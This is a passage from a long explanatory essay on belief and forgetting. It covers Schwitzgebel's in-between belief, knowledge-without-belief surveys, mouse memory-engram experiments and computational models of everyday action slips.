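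Tumulty (2014), in *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, gives a reason to doubt that Ben ever believed the bridge was open. In her example, Frances could have said at any time that her friend Harry's birthday is on 13 April, but she is overwhelmed with work and lets the day pass. Nothing apart from the lapse itself suggests that she believes his birthday is in, say, August. Tumulty thinks that explaining the lapse by such a belief relies on the mistaken assumption that whenever someone fails at one cognitive activity, they succeed at another. If she is right, Ben can fail to act on the closure without believing that the bridge is open.

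### He shifts, or he believes both

Darrell Rowbottom suggested that some people who seem to half-believe something have a degree of belief that depends heavily on context. When he reads the email, Ben might be 99 per cent confident that the bridge is closed, but only 5 per cent confident when he is driving. Schwitzgebel concedes that this account is tempting for Ben in particular, since it seems natural to say that he fully believed the bridge was closed when he read the email and just didn't retain the belief.

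It is hard to say what Ben believes the rest of the time. Over lunch, for example, he is neither reading the email nor driving, and he is thinking about something else. People don't lose their beliefs when they turn to another topic, and we can't read his general attitude off a list of momentary confidence levels. It is also hard to see how anyone could confirm the 5 per cent figure. If a passenger asks Ben how confident he is, or offers him a bet on the bridge, that reminds him of the email. The only evidence for low confidence is his driving, and he might take the same route if he weren't thinking about the bridge at all.

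Schwitzgebel reads Brie Gertler, with some hesitation, as holding that people in such cases believe both things. If being ready to affirm a claim sincerely is enough for believing it, and a settled pattern of spontaneous behaviour is also enough, then Ben believes both that the bridge is closed and that it is open. Schwitzgebel objects that this tells a listener almost nothing until someone explains when Ben acts in each way, and that after this explanation the double attribution adds only confusion. He also thinks flatly contradictory beliefs are impossible, because nobody's dispositions can closely match both patterns at once.

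Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, answer that attributing both beliefs adds something because it describes what a person has stored. They think that people keep inconsistent beliefs in separate stores. Andy Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, also argues for dividing beliefs up so that information can serve some purposes and not others. But even if people can have contradictory beliefs, Ben has them only if he has stored the claim that the bridge is open, and his story gives little reason to think he has.

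More plausibly, Ben has an old belief that he didn't update. He has known for years that his way to work goes over the bridge, and he may have stored the news of the closure without revising that belief. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since a usual route can be temporarily blocked, but if he relied on the old belief when he planned the chores, he would have concluded that the cleaner's was out of his way.

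### He is somewhere in between

Schwitzgebel himself thinks it is not quite right to say either that Ben believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't. Schwitzgebel takes a belief to be a cluster of dispositions. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the example of someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin, and who tells others so, draws conclusions from it, skates warily, shudders and imagines disasters. Someone can have some of these dispositions and lack others, and no sharp line separates having enough of them to count as believing from having too few.

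The same happens with other words for tendencies. Schwitzgebel's computer is nearly always stable but tends to crash after a print job. He might call it stable when talking to someone who wants to play games on a plane. A careful description would say when it is likely to crash, rather than simply whether it is stable. Ben's tendencies can also depend on the circumstances. Before he sets off, he might be disposed to take the correct turn if the car in front takes it, and to drive straight on to the bridge if it doesn't.

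Someone who holds that Ben believes the bridge is closed could treat his forgetfulness as an excuse. A skater who gives no warning because the sun has blinded him to the other skaters still believes that the ice is thin. Perhaps Ben's absent-mindedness excuses his wrong turn in the same way. Schwitzgebel accepts such excuses but says they must have limits, because otherwise one could defend any attribution of belief by excusing every exception. His rough test is whether accepting the excuse would make the attribution useless. By that test, one wrong turn is easy to excuse, but two wrong turns, a late start and a badly planned errand are much harder, because by then "Ben believes that the bridge is closed" is a poor guide to what he will do.

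Ben's wife might well say, "You know the bridge is closed". If she is right, the in-between answer conflicts with the principle, held by most philosophers who study knowledge, that people believe whatever they know. Schwitzgebel rejects that principle. He prefers to say that Ben knows about the closure all along but only partly believes it, because knowledge is a capacity, which Ben has, and belief is a tendency, which he has only in part. But Ben will also say that he forgot, and forgetting something seems incompatible with knowing it. The two are compatible if "forgot" refers only to a failure of access, since someone can know a thing that doesn't come to mind when it is needed.

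Schwitzgebel prefers dispositionalism, but he argues that cases like Ben's arise on every leading theory of belief. For a functionalist, a state can have some of a belief's typical effects and lack others. For an interpretationist, a person's behaviour may fit the relevant pattern only partly. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel's earlier paper, raised a difficulty for representationalists, which is that representations seem to be either wholly present or wholly absent, whereas belief comes in degrees. But representationalists also require the representation to play the right role in a person's thinking, and it can play that role partly. Their image of a sentence in a "belief box" suggests that a person either believes something or doesn't, but their theory doesn't require this.

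He also thinks that people partly choose how to classify such cases. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017) lists some kinds of partial forgetting among the cases where the facts allow more than one reasonable classification. He would choose to make belief depend on how people live, because otherwise people like Juliet could take comfort from their good opinions while treating others badly. That is a serious reason in her case, but it matters much less what anyone calls Ben's state of mind.

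### A stored belief that he did not retrieve

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think representationalists can easily explain Ben's case by saying that he stored the belief that the bridge is closed but failed to access it while driving. If ordinary speakers find it hard to say whether Ben believes the bridge is closed, that reflects how people talk about belief and doesn't settle what he has stored. Access also comes in degrees, since a belief may be available to more or fewer mental systems, more or less easily, and in a wider or narrower range of conditions.

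This may explain more than a list of Ben's dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that a disposition causes nothing on its own. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and a disposition to turn off before the bridge likewise needs a mental event to trigger it, such as the activation of a memory. They also describe an experiment in which people sorted playing cards. Those who had to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and made fewer errors than those who had to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although the two piles contain the same cards. A dispositionalist can record this difference, but a representationalist can explain it by pointing out that the slower group has to work with two negations.

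The retrieval account has another advantage in Ben's case. When he remembers the email, he should turn the car round, expect to be late and perhaps realise that he could have gone to the cleaner's himself. A single memory that affects all three would explain why these changes happen at the same moment, while a list of dispositions alone gives no reason to expect that. Schwitzgebel himself finds such coordination somewhat amazing, but he doesn't offer a mechanism for it. When someone tells him that John has replaced Georgia as head of department, he at once becomes disposed to take questions to John, put forms in John's box and look for John in the head's office.

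But "he failed to retrieve it" can simply restate the fact that Ben drove to the bridge. It becomes an explanation when we can predict which cues will work. Nothing in the account so far predicts that seeing the bridge would remind him and the familiar junction wouldn't, or explains why the shock of the first day didn't help on the second. Failed retrieval also doesn't explain the oversight if Ben had the detour in mind, because then he failed to infer that it passed the cleaner's. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest using response times to tell stored beliefs from conclusions worked out on the spot, since people take longer to answer when they have to infer, other things being equal. If Ben paused before agreeing that his new route passed the cleaner's, that would suggest he had never stored it. They caution that this is only a relative measure, because someone may take a long time to retrieve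 a password they haven't used for months.

Dispositionalists can accept all of this and still deny that the stored memory is the belief. They would say that the memory helps explain Ben's dispositions, and that "believes" describes those dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if representations explain these dispositions, a scientific account should identify beliefs with the representations. Their account better explains how Ben's behaviour changes, but that doesn't settle what the everyday word refers to.

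### Driving by habit

People usually explain an action by a desire and a belief. Ben takes this road because he wants to get to work and believes it will take him there. Amaya, in *Out of Habit*, argues that slips don't fit this pattern. In a slip, people set out to do something they know how to do and, without changing their minds, do something else. For example, a woman who has just moved house returns the rental truck and then finds herself driving to her old address. She intends to go home and knows where she now lives. Amaya argues that a habit connects the intention to the action. A habit, in his sense, is a disposition, built up by practice, to carry out an intention in a way that has worked before.

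One could defend the usual pattern by saying that a slip isn't really intentional. Amaya answers that the habit serves the intention. The woman drives to a place where she used to live, not to her dentist. She also makes each turn on purpose, and noticing the mistake is normally enough to stop it. In the Stroop task, by contrast, people have to name the colour a word appears in while the word names a different colour, and even those who know the trick make mistakes or slow down.

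Amaya's main example is the killing of Oscar Grant on a station platform in Oakland on 1 January 2009. The police officer Johannes Mehserle warned Grant that he would use his taser, then shot him with his gun. The prosecution argued that the shooting was intentional, since Mehserle carried the gun and the taser on opposite sides of his body and they felt very different in the hand. Amaya treats the shooting as a slip. He points out that Mehserle first moved back, which makes sense with a taser because it doesn't work at very close range. Mehserle also pulled the trigger only once, although police officers learn to fire a gun two or three times. If Amaya is right, Mehserle's intention to use the taser was shaping his movements even as he held the gun.

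Another defence is that the person briefly has a false belief, for instance that the old address is home. Amaya thinks the only reason to say this is to preserve the belief-and-desire model, and that it makes the rest of the person's behaviour harder to interpret. On his account, the information that would have prevented the mistake did not become active in time. The person notices nothing wrong, and Amaya's *The Argument from Slips* compares slips with perceptual illusions, which people cannot tell apart from accurate perception while they last. Carruthers also holds, in *Mental actions*, that a wide range of actions falls outside the belief-and-desire model.

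Amaya allows that beliefs guide some of what a person does in a slip. Ben is driving in that direction because he wants to get to work and believes his office is there. But that desire and belief don't explain why he takes the one road he knows is blocked. Habit seems to explain this better than a passing belief that the bridge is open.

Habit doesn't explain Ben's mistake about the dry cleaning so well. He has driven to the bridge many times, but he had to think about who should collect the clothes, and that meant assuming something about his route. Belief and desire explain this mistake quite well, since he wanted to avoid a special trip and believed the cleaner's was out of his way. The two mistakes come from the same email, but they may need different explanations.

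### What an inspector would find

Suppose someone could examine Ben's brain while he drives and tell what its states are about. If we read the verdicts as claims about inner states, this person would look for different things depending on the verdict.

| Verdict on Ben | What an inspector should expect |
|---|---|
| He believes that it is closed | A state that guides what he says and concludes about the closure, and a separate habit or alief that guides the driving |
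| He believes that it is open | A state that guides his driving and planning as if the bridge were open, and something else behind what he says |
| He shifts | Confidence in the closure that is high when he reads the email and low at the wheel |
| He believes both | Two lasting states with opposite contents, each with its own effects |
| He is in between | Any machinery that produces his mixed dispositions |
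| He has a stored belief that he did not retrieve | A memory of the closure that lasts throughout but is inactive at the wheel |

Even a perfect inspection of Ben's brain would not settle some of these disagreements. Marley-Payne describes Ben neutrally as having two belief-like states, one that guides what he says and consciously judges and one that guides the rest of his behaviour. Gendler counts only the first as a belief, Hunter the second, and Gertler perhaps both. Finding both states would not show which philosopher is right. On both the shifting view and the retrieval account, the closure could also be active in Ben's mind when he reads the email and inactive while he drives. The two views would then differ only over whether the inactive memory is still a belief.

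Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, question whether there have to be separate states to find. They think that a person's unconscious mind is a mass of dispositions, and that we simplify it when we attribute beliefs to the person. But their examples are prejudice and fear, where likes, dislikes and emotions can explain the behaviour without any contrary belief. Ben has no preference for closed bridges, so that part of their argument doesn't apply to him.

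Jenson (2015) draws the more radical conclusion that there may be no such thing as belief. He argues that something probably doesn't exist if independent ways of measuring it give wildly different results, and that what people report and what they do diverge so much that belief may fail this test. Ben's answer suggests that he believes the bridge is closed, while his driving suggests that he doesn't. But asking him about the bridge reminds him of the email, so the two measurements are made under different conditions. We would expect them to disagree if he has a memory that a question can activate but a familiar road can't.

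An inspector could still settle whether Ben has any state that represents the bridge as open. If Ben had only a driving habit and an inactive memory of the email, the claim that he has two stored beliefs with opposite contents would be false. Hunter could still say that Ben believes the bridge is open, because Hunter thinks that belief consists in how Ben is disposed to act. The best time to look might be while Ben is planning the chores, when habit has less influence and he has to rely on some idea of how he will get to work.

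## The date that will not come to mind

Jean is sure that he knows no English history. Someone asks him for some dates anyway, including the year Queen Elizabeth died, and he answers "1603", feeling that he is guessing. Many of his answers turn out to be right. Surprised, he concludes that he did know some English history after all. The philosopher Colin Radford, who described this case in 1966, argued that Jean knew the date without believing it.

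Jean is almost the reverse of Ben, who would have said with complete confidence that the bridge was closed but didn't act on it, whereas Jean gives the right answer with no confidence in it. If Radford is right, "he knows the date" can be true because of something Jean has kept from his schooldays, while "he believes that is the date" requires something more.

Radford and Schwitzgebel both reject the principle that people believe whatever they know. David Armstrong replied to Radford that Jean's case isn't clear enough to test a theory, and that philosophers should first work out what knowledge and belief are from better evidence. Radford answered that perhaps the case was clear, and that his opponents had learned their definition of knowledge from too narrow a range of examples. If so, people who never learned that definition should be more likely to agree with him. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel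 tested this prediction in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (2011), and also pointed out that an unclear case can itself be evidence. If one theory predicts that Jean will clearly know the date but not clearly believe it, and its rival doesn't predict this, people's uncertainty about his belief favours the first theory.

### What people say about Kate

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel offered passers-by on the University of Wisconsin–Madison campus a candy bar for filling in a short questionnaire. Each person read one story and answered one yes-or-no question, about either whether the character knew something or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

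In the story based on Radford's, Kate has gone over the date of Queen Elizabeth's death many times and recited it to a friend a few hours before her exam. She is relieved when it comes up as the last question. Then the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics, nothing comes to mind, and she writes "1603" as a guess. In other stories, Juliet treats student athletes as less able, although her own records show that they do at least as well as other students. Jamie, who has been watching a silly horror film about aliens that hatch in taps, shouts "Don't do it!" when her friend goes to pour a glass of water. Tim insists that his wife would never cheat on him, although she has told him she is cheating and he has become anxious whenever she is late.

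| Character and claim | Said the character knows it | Said the character believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Kate: Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 | 87% | 37% |
| Ben: the bridge is closed | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet: athletes are as capable as other students | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie: only water will come out of the tap | 83% | 30% |
| Tim: his wife is cheating on him | 87% | 67% |

Nobody answered both questions, so these figures don't directly show how many people would say that Kate knows the date without believing it. But if the two groups were alike, subtraction gives a minimum. Since 87% said that she knows the date and only 37% said that she believes it, at least 50% would say that she knows it and deny that she believes it. The same subtraction gives 17% for Ben and 20% for Tim, and neither difference was statistically significant.

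When Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel asked instead whether Kate "thought" that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, 77% of readers said yes, about twice as many as said she believed it. They suggest that some readers took "think" to mean "guess". In another version, Kate writes "1613", a date she had never learned, and 27% said she believed it. That isn't significantly fewer than the 37% for the correct date, so readers who ascribed belief may have been going by what she wrote rather than what she had stored.

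They also asked 40 people directly whether someone can know that something is true without believing it, and 21 said yes. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four further studies and reaches a similar conclusion, that philosophers should stop taking for granted that knowledge requires belief.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the pattern as Schwitzgebel explained Ben's case, by treating knowledge as a capacity and belief as a tendency. Someone may be able to juggle six balls and still drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Kate has the capacity to come up with the date, but for a minute she lacks the tendency to rely on it. They add that she knew the date only if she wrote "1603" because of what she had learned, and not as a lucky guess.

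So whether Kate knows depends on a fact about her memory that nobody can learn from the exam paper. Radford's original case gives better evidence of such a fact, because Jean gets many dates right. Someone choosing at random among a hundred plausible years would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting three dates in a row right.

### A belief hidden by panic

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, argue that Kate believes the date throughout. People know from childhood that 7 + 5 = 12 but think about it only occasionally, so the belief that knowledge requires must be dispositional. All the evidence in the story that Kate doesn't believe the date, such as her blank mind and her feeling of guessing, concerns only what she consciously thinks during that minute.

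An obvious objection is that Kate can't be disposed to recall the date, because she fails to recall it when asked. Rose and Schaffer reply that a disposition can be present but masked. A carefully packaged glass doesn't shatter when hit, but it is still fragile. Kate's panic masks her disposition in the same way. The date is in her memory, it presumably guides her "guess", and she will probably recall it later that day.

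They predicted that people who had the dispositional sense in mind would say Kate believes the date. First they gave the original story to a new group and asked each person both questions. About half said that she knew the date but did not believe it, as the earlier results had suggested. Then they asked about belief in two other ways. In one version, they asked whether Kate still believed the date and explained in brackets that this meant having it somewhere in her mind, whether or not she could get at it. In the other, they kept the question about Kate unchanged but added Dave, who has studied as hard as she has and is sleeping through the exam. Readers first had to say whether Dave believed the date while asleep, and 83% said he did.

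| Version | Number of people | Kate knows and believes | Kate knows but does not believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 35 | 29% | 51% |
| Question with the explanation | 46 | 61% | 20% |
| Original question, after one about Dave | 53 | 47% | 19% |

Jamie's story gave similar results. With the explanation, 63% said she both knew and believed that only water would come out, and 54% said so after a question about a friend who had fallen asleep during the film.

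The explanation in brackets comes close to giving people the answer. Anyone who thinks Kate has the date in memory can hardly deny that she believes it in that sense. Rose and Schaffer credit Joshua Knobe with the worry that the question might introduce a new meaning for "believe" instead of bringing out an existing one. The explanation also fits badly with their own definition of dispositional belief as information available to mind, because information Kate could not access would not obviously be available to her.

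The version with Dave is better evidence because its questions about Kate use ordinary words. Just thinking about a sleeper cut the share who said she knew without believing from about half to about a fifth. But not all of that shift was toward saying she believed, since the share who denied both knowledge and belief rose from 9% to 23%.

Rose and Schaffer don't extend this reply to Juliet, who they think has two lasting beliefs that conflict. They suspect that people say she knows better because they want to blame her. When they replaced her with a professor who thinks on reflection that it is Saturday but behaves as if it were Wednesday, answers varied, and the most common, at 37%, was that he neither knew nor believed it.

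Both sides agree on what happened inside Kate. She stored the date, panic kept her from recalling it normally, and it still influenced what she wrote. They disagree about whether "believes" applies to someone in that condition, and the surveys suggest that ordinary speakers will apply the word or withhold it depending on what they have just been thinking about.

### A surname forgotten over sixty years

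Kate's panic will pass, but other failures of recall are permanent. In his first year at university, Schwitzgebel lived across the hall from a man named Konstantin and had a full and correct belief about his surname. He expects to have no memory of Konstantin by the age of eighty. At many points in between, he will recall the surname in some situations but not in others.

It is hard to say when the belief ends. If it stays in place and becomes harder to reach, it must still go from present to absent at some point, and Schwitzgebel thinks it odd to say that this happens at a particular moment. His *In-Between Believing* (2001) argues that such in-between states are common.

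Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, replies that the memory might remain intact while access to it stops in an instant, and that the belief might end at that instant. Suppose that at forty Schwitzgebel could recall the surname from any of a dozen cues, such as its first letter or a photograph of the hallway. By sixty only three still work, and one day the last one fails. He would lose access at that exact moment, even though he wouldn't notice it.

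But the loss of the last cue would be a strange place to mark the end of the belief. If, the day before, only the smell of the dormitory's floor polish could have brought the surname back, few people would say that he still fully believed it then. A person can lose the last cue suddenly even if the belief fades gradually. This fits Frise's description of the process of forgetting as a series of states in which a person forgets something to a greater and greater extent.

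Rowbottom also objects that recall always depends on circumstances. Even when the two lived across the hall from each other, Schwitzgebel wouldn't have remembered Konstantin's surname if he had been blind drunk. If such dependence is enough to put someone between believing and not believing, then Schwitzgebel never fully believed that Konstantin had that surname, and nobody fully believes anything.

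The idea of masking lets us judge how well a person recalls something under normal conditions and ignore what happens when they are drunk or in a panic. Drink masks a memory that is otherwise in good order, whereas at sixty the surname may not come to mind even on an ordinary sober afternoon. This doesn't give us a sharp boundary, because there is none between normal and abnormal conditions. The comparison with a packed glass is also imperfect, because packaging is outside the glass, while panic and the changes that come with age are conditions of Kate's own brain. If a blockage in the brain never lifted, it would be hard to decide whether it was hiding a belief or had ended one.

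### A different answer for each task

Try to name an English word that ends in "mt". Many people can't, although they can say at once that "dreamt" is such a word when someone shows it to them. The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo use this example in *Fragmentation and Information Access* to argue that one can't predict what people will do just from a list of the information they possess. One also has to say which information is available to them for which task. For someone who gets stuck, part of the description might look like this:

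| Task | What the person has available |
|---|---|
| Name an English word that ends in "mt" | No suitable word |
| Say whether "dreamt" is an English word that ends in "mt" | That it is |
| Write down the sentence "I dreamt about the sea" | How to spell "dreamt" |

If we answered only yes or no to whether this person knows that "dreamt" ends in "mt", we would fail to predict at least one of the rows.

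Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience* builds the idea into decision theory. The standard theory gives a person one set of probabilities *P*, and the rational act is the one with the highest expected value:

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*) · *U*(*a*, *s*)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, and *U*(*a*, *s*) is how good the result would be if the person did *a* and the world were in state *s*. Elga and Rayo replace the single *P* with a family of probabilities *P*<sub>c</sub>, one for each kind of choice *c* the person may face.

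Suppose a quiz costs £1 to enter and pays £10 to anyone who names an English word ending in "mt". Someone who sees only a 5% chance of thinking of one expects to lose 50p, since 0.05 × £10 − £1 = −£0.50, and so stays out. If the quiz instead asks whether "dreamt" is such a word, the same person may be 99% sure of the answer and expect to gain £8.90. On the standard theory, this combination makes no sense, because someone who is 99% sure that "dreamt" ends in "mt" should also be 99% sure that saying "dreamt" would win the first quiz, and should therefore enter and say it. If the person has separate probabilities for the two tasks, it is reasonable to stay out of the first quiz and enter the second.

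This model gives up the idea that a person has one state of belief for every purpose, but it can describe people like Kate without requiring a verdict on whether they have the belief. It can have separate rows for reciting the date to a friend, writing something in the blank under pressure, and saying confidently when the queen died. Konstantin's surname can drop out of one row after another over the years, and no single row has to mark the end of the belief.

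But such a table can record what someone managed to do without explaining how they did it. It also doesn't settle whether anything is still stored. A man of eighty who has forgotten Konstantin and a man who never met him may have the same blanks in every row, though only the first has forgotten anything. And no one can be sure that a table is complete, because the right cue may be one that nobody has tried.

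### Bringing a memory back with light

In mice, researchers can cue a memory in a way that everyday life never does, by switching on some of the cells that were active when the animal learned something. Brain cells turn on a particular gene when they have been strongly active, and the researchers inject a virus that makes any cell using this gene also produce a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the animal's food blocks production of the protein, so they remove the drug just before the lesson and restore it afterwards. From then on, blue light through a thin fibre makes the cells that made the protein fire.

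In 2012 Xu Liu and colleagues in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT used this method in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. They gave mice electric shocks in one chamber, then moved them somewhere else and shone the light on the labelled cells. The mice froze in fear. Mice in three comparison groups did not freeze in response to the light. The first group had the light-sensitive protein but had never been shocked. The second had been shocked, but their labelled cells had only a fluorescent protein. The third had been shocked in one place, but their labelled cells had been active in a different, harmless place. So neither the light alone nor the firing of just any set of cells was enough to cause the freezing.

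In 2015, Tomás Ryan and colleagues in the same laboratory studied what happens when a mouse no longer shows the memory. They labelled cells while mice learned to fear a chamber. Straight afterwards they gave some of the mice anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins and so prevents lasting memories from forming normally, and gave the others salt water. When the mice returned to the chamber, those given anisomycin froze much less than the others. But when the researchers shone the light on the labelled cells in another chamber, the two groups froze about equally.

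Ryan and colleagues also compared labelled cells with their unlabelled neighbours. In mice that remembered normally, the labelled cells had stronger connections and more dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where cells receive signals. The drug had prevented both changes, but the pattern of connections between labelled cells had survived. The researchers proposed that this pattern stores the memory and that the stronger connections let ordinary cues retrieve it.

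In 2017, Dheeraj Roy and colleagues found that light still brought the memory back eight days after learning, though weak light brought it back only partly. When they blocked the labelled cells' connections to the next stage of the circuit, light no longer brought the memory back. When they made the cells produce more of a protein that increases the number of spines, the mice froze again in the chamber without the light.

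Experimenters caused these memory failures with a drug, but in 2018 Axel Guskjolen and colleagues studied a natural one. Infant mice quickly forget a place where they received shocks, much as people forget their first years. The researchers labelled cells in infant mice and stimulated them when the mice were adults, which recovered the fear up to three months after the shocks. In 2024 James O'Leary and colleagues reported related results for mice that had forgotten which objects they had seen. Stimulating labelled cells helped the mice recall an object, and inhibiting the cells prevented recall. The team concluded that in ordinary forgetting, a memory may switch from an accessible state to an inaccessible one.

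Other memories do seem to disappear. In 2018, Kareem Abdou and colleagues taught mice to fear a sound and then caused complete amnesia for that memory. They used light to stimulate the nerve fibres that carry sound to the amygdala, which is central to fear, but the memory did not come back. A second, related fear memory survived, although the two shared many cells. This is quite close to what happened to Henry, who lost one belief about his keys and kept the rest.

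These experiments do not establish that forgotten surnames are still stored in people's brains. Freezing is a crude sign of memory, because a mouse that freezes under the light may be remembering the chamber or may just be afraid. Fearing a place where something painful happened is also quite different from knowing a date. Researchers can use this method only if they labelled the cells at the time of learning, and nobody labelled Kate's when she was studying.

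The label also makes the results harder to interpret. The researchers added it to record which cells were active during the lesson. When the light brings the fear back, the brain must have kept whatever leads from those cells to freezing, but it may not have kept any way of finding them from the sight of the chamber. Roy and colleagues' treatment restored that route, but they too delivered it to cells they had already labelled. Unsuccessful stimulation is also inconclusive, for the same reason as a failed cue. Abdou and colleagues have good evidence that the memory had gone from the circuit they stimulated, but some trace of it may have survived elsewhere.

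### Whether "forgot" names one state

Frise thinks one definition can cover all forms of forgetting. On his definition, a person forgets something if they have learned it, fail to access it, and either intend to access it or find it inaccessible. Someone has therefore forgotten an old locker combination that no effort could bring back, even when they aren't trying to remember it. Someone who is asked for the fifth US president and has "James Monroe" on the tip of their tongue has also forgotten the name, because they are trying to access it and failing, although they still know it.

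The definition does explain why we use one word, but it doesn't pick out one internal state. Something can be inaccessible because no trace of it is left or because no cue can retrieve the trace that remains. The state of the memory also doesn't always settle whether someone has forgotten. Frise imagines that he means to phone a friend at noon, but noon passes without the call entering his mind. He has forgotten to call. If he had asked his wife to remind him and stopped trying to remember himself, then on his view he would not have forgotten, even though his intention to call was still stored and still hadn't come to mind.

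So "forgot" covers at least two internal conditions, loss of storage and failure of access. In the mice, these can look identical until someone turns on the light. There may also be no sharp boundary between them. The mice in Ryan's experiment had lost the stronger connections and the extra spines, and we call this a failure of access only because what remained was enough to produce the fear when the cells fired. If more of the connections had gone, the light might have produced only a faint reaction or none, and the memory might have gone from inaccessible to nonexistent without any single lost connection marking the change.

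Much psychological research suggests that memory reconstructs information instead of keeping finished copies. If so, Kate might have no stored record of the date 1603, only material from which she can usually reconstruct it. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, argues that if believing something requires a special relation to a representation of it, then there are no stored beliefs. That would undermine Rose and Schaffer's view that the date stays in Kate's memory throughout the exam. Kate would still differ from someone who has lost the date for good, because she will be able to reconstruct it when she calms down.

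## Slips in making tea and coffee, and a network that makes them

Someone makes a pot of tea, boils the kettle again and starts pouring the water into the full pot. Unlike Kate, who had learned her date well before the exam, this person has no memory of something they have only just done. Psychologists have collected many such lapses and built computer models that make similar ones, but they disagree about whether a system that can forget the sugar needs any part that stands for adding sugar.

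### What people's slips have in common

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined about 1,000 incidents, about 200 of which he had collected himself. Others came from reports of pilots' errors and from diaries of slips that the psychologist James Reason had people keep. Norman sorted the incidents by what had gone wrong between the intention and the action.

| What went wrong | Example |
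|---|---|
| Leaving out a step | Not putting water in the coffee maker |
| Repeating a step | Taking out a second cigarette instead of lighting the one already in one's mouth |
| Capture by a stronger habit | Stopping on the way to the car to put on Wellington boots and a gardening jacket |
| Losing the intention | Staring into the refrigerator and wondering why one is there |
| Too vague an idea of the target | Putting the lid of the sugar bowl on the coffee cup |
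| Taking a thought for a deed | Thinking of asking someone to make more coffee, saying nothing, and later complaining that there is none |

Norman explained slips by schemas, which are organised units of knowledge that control sequences of actions. Each schema has a level of activation and a set of conditions that trigger it. To stop at the fish shop on his way home from the university, Norman needs a schema for leaving his usual route. If that schema isn't active enough when he reaches the turning, the schema for driving home carries on and he arrives without any fish. Something similar happened to Ben at the bridge, and Norman also attributes the slip to something that wasn't active at the right moment.

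Reason's diaries, as summarised in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (Botvinick and Plaut, 2004), also showed that people slip mostly when they are distracted, and mostly at points where what they have just done could lead to more than one next action. They usually carry out a familiar sequence, complete and in the right order, that belongs somewhere else. They may repeat something from earlier in the task, skip to something later, or drift into a different task, usually one they perform more often.

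Diaries include only the slips that people notice. Norman pointed out that someone who forgets both an action and the intention behind it has little to alert them to the error, so the collections probably undercount omissions. *Detection of Everyday Errors* draws on a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes to examine how people notice their errors.

### Units that compete for control

In 2000 the psychologists Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice published a computer model of making coffee that gives each part of the task its own unit. Units at the bottom stand for simple actions, such as picking up a spoon, and units above them for larger parts of the task, such as adding sugar. An active unit passes activation down to the units for its parts, and special units for goals control this flow. Units on the same level inhibit one another, so the most active one suppresses the others. The unit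 for a simple action shuts off once the action is done, but the unit for adding sugar must stay active until the model has achieved all the sub-goals of adding sugar.

Cooper and Shallice could make this model slip in several ways. It left out steps when they weakened the flow from higher units to lower ones, and repeated steps when they weakened the inhibition between rival units.

Botvinick and Plaut thought the model impressive but found several gaps in it. Its designers had built the hierarchy in by hand, and it was unclear how anyone could learn one. They also described a waiter with three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls. A single unit for adding sugar can't vary the amount with the customer, while a separate unit for each amount doesn't capture how much the routines have in common. Without extra machinery, the model also couldn't repeat a whole sub-task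 after doing something else in between, as people sometimes do when they add sugar, then cream, then sugar again.

### A network that learns to make coffee

Botvinick and Plaut's own model is a neural network that takes in a description of what is in front of it and selects the next action. It has no units for sub-tasks. Twenty input units describe the object in view by features such as "cup", "brown liquid" and "torn", and nineteen more describe the object in hand. Two of the twenty carry an instruction to make coffee or tea, but only on the first step. The network has nineteen output units, one for each action, and carries out the action whose unit is most active. Some actions, such as "pick up" and "pour", change things, while others, such as "look at the spoon", only bring a new object into view. A small simulated kitchen then computes the result and supplies the next input.

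Between the inputs and the outputs are fifty hidden units. Unlike the hidden units of Network A, they also receive their own activations from the step before:

**h**(*t*) = σ(*W* **x**(*t*) + *R* **h**(*t* − 1))

Here **x**(*t*) is the list of inputs at step *t*, **h**(*t*) is the list of fifty hidden activations, *W* and *R* are tables of weights, and σ is the logistic curve. Because **h**(*t* − 1) depends on the step before it, and so on back, the hidden units can carry information from many steps earlier.

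The network learned from example sequences. Making coffee took 37 steps, which included adding coffee grounds to hot water, adding sugar and cream, and drinking the coffee. The sugar came from either a packet or a bowl, and was added before the cream in half of the coffee sequences and after it in the other half, which gave four versions. Making tea took 20 steps and had two versions, both with sugar but no cream. Training also included 267 single situations, each paired with every action that would make physical sense in it, so that the network could learn, for instance, that one has to be holding something to put it down.

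At each step the desired output was the correct next action, and the training program then supplied the correct next scene, whatever the network's output. After 20,000 passes through the examples, Botvinick and Plaut ran the network by itself 300 times, and it made no errors. In the 100 runs without an instruction, it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times, depending on the random pattern they had put in its hidden units at the start of the run.

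The network can't get some of these steps right from the scene alone. When it has just stirred in the cream, it has a spoon in hand and a cup of light brown liquid in view. It should put down the spoon and drink if the sugar is already in, and otherwise turn to the sugar. Dissolved sugar isn't visible, so the inputs are the same in both cases and only the hidden units can determine which action it takes.

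Botvinick and Plaut compared the network's hidden patterns while it adds cream before sugar with those while it adds cream after sugar. The two series run roughly parallel, because the actions are the same, but slightly apart. The patterns for adding sugar to tea and to coffee are related in the same way. The network can therefore handle the waiter's problem without a choice between one unit and three. After retraining on the waiter's customers' orders, it made all three kinds of coffee correctly, using very similar patterns for the steps they shared.

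### How the network loses track of the sugar

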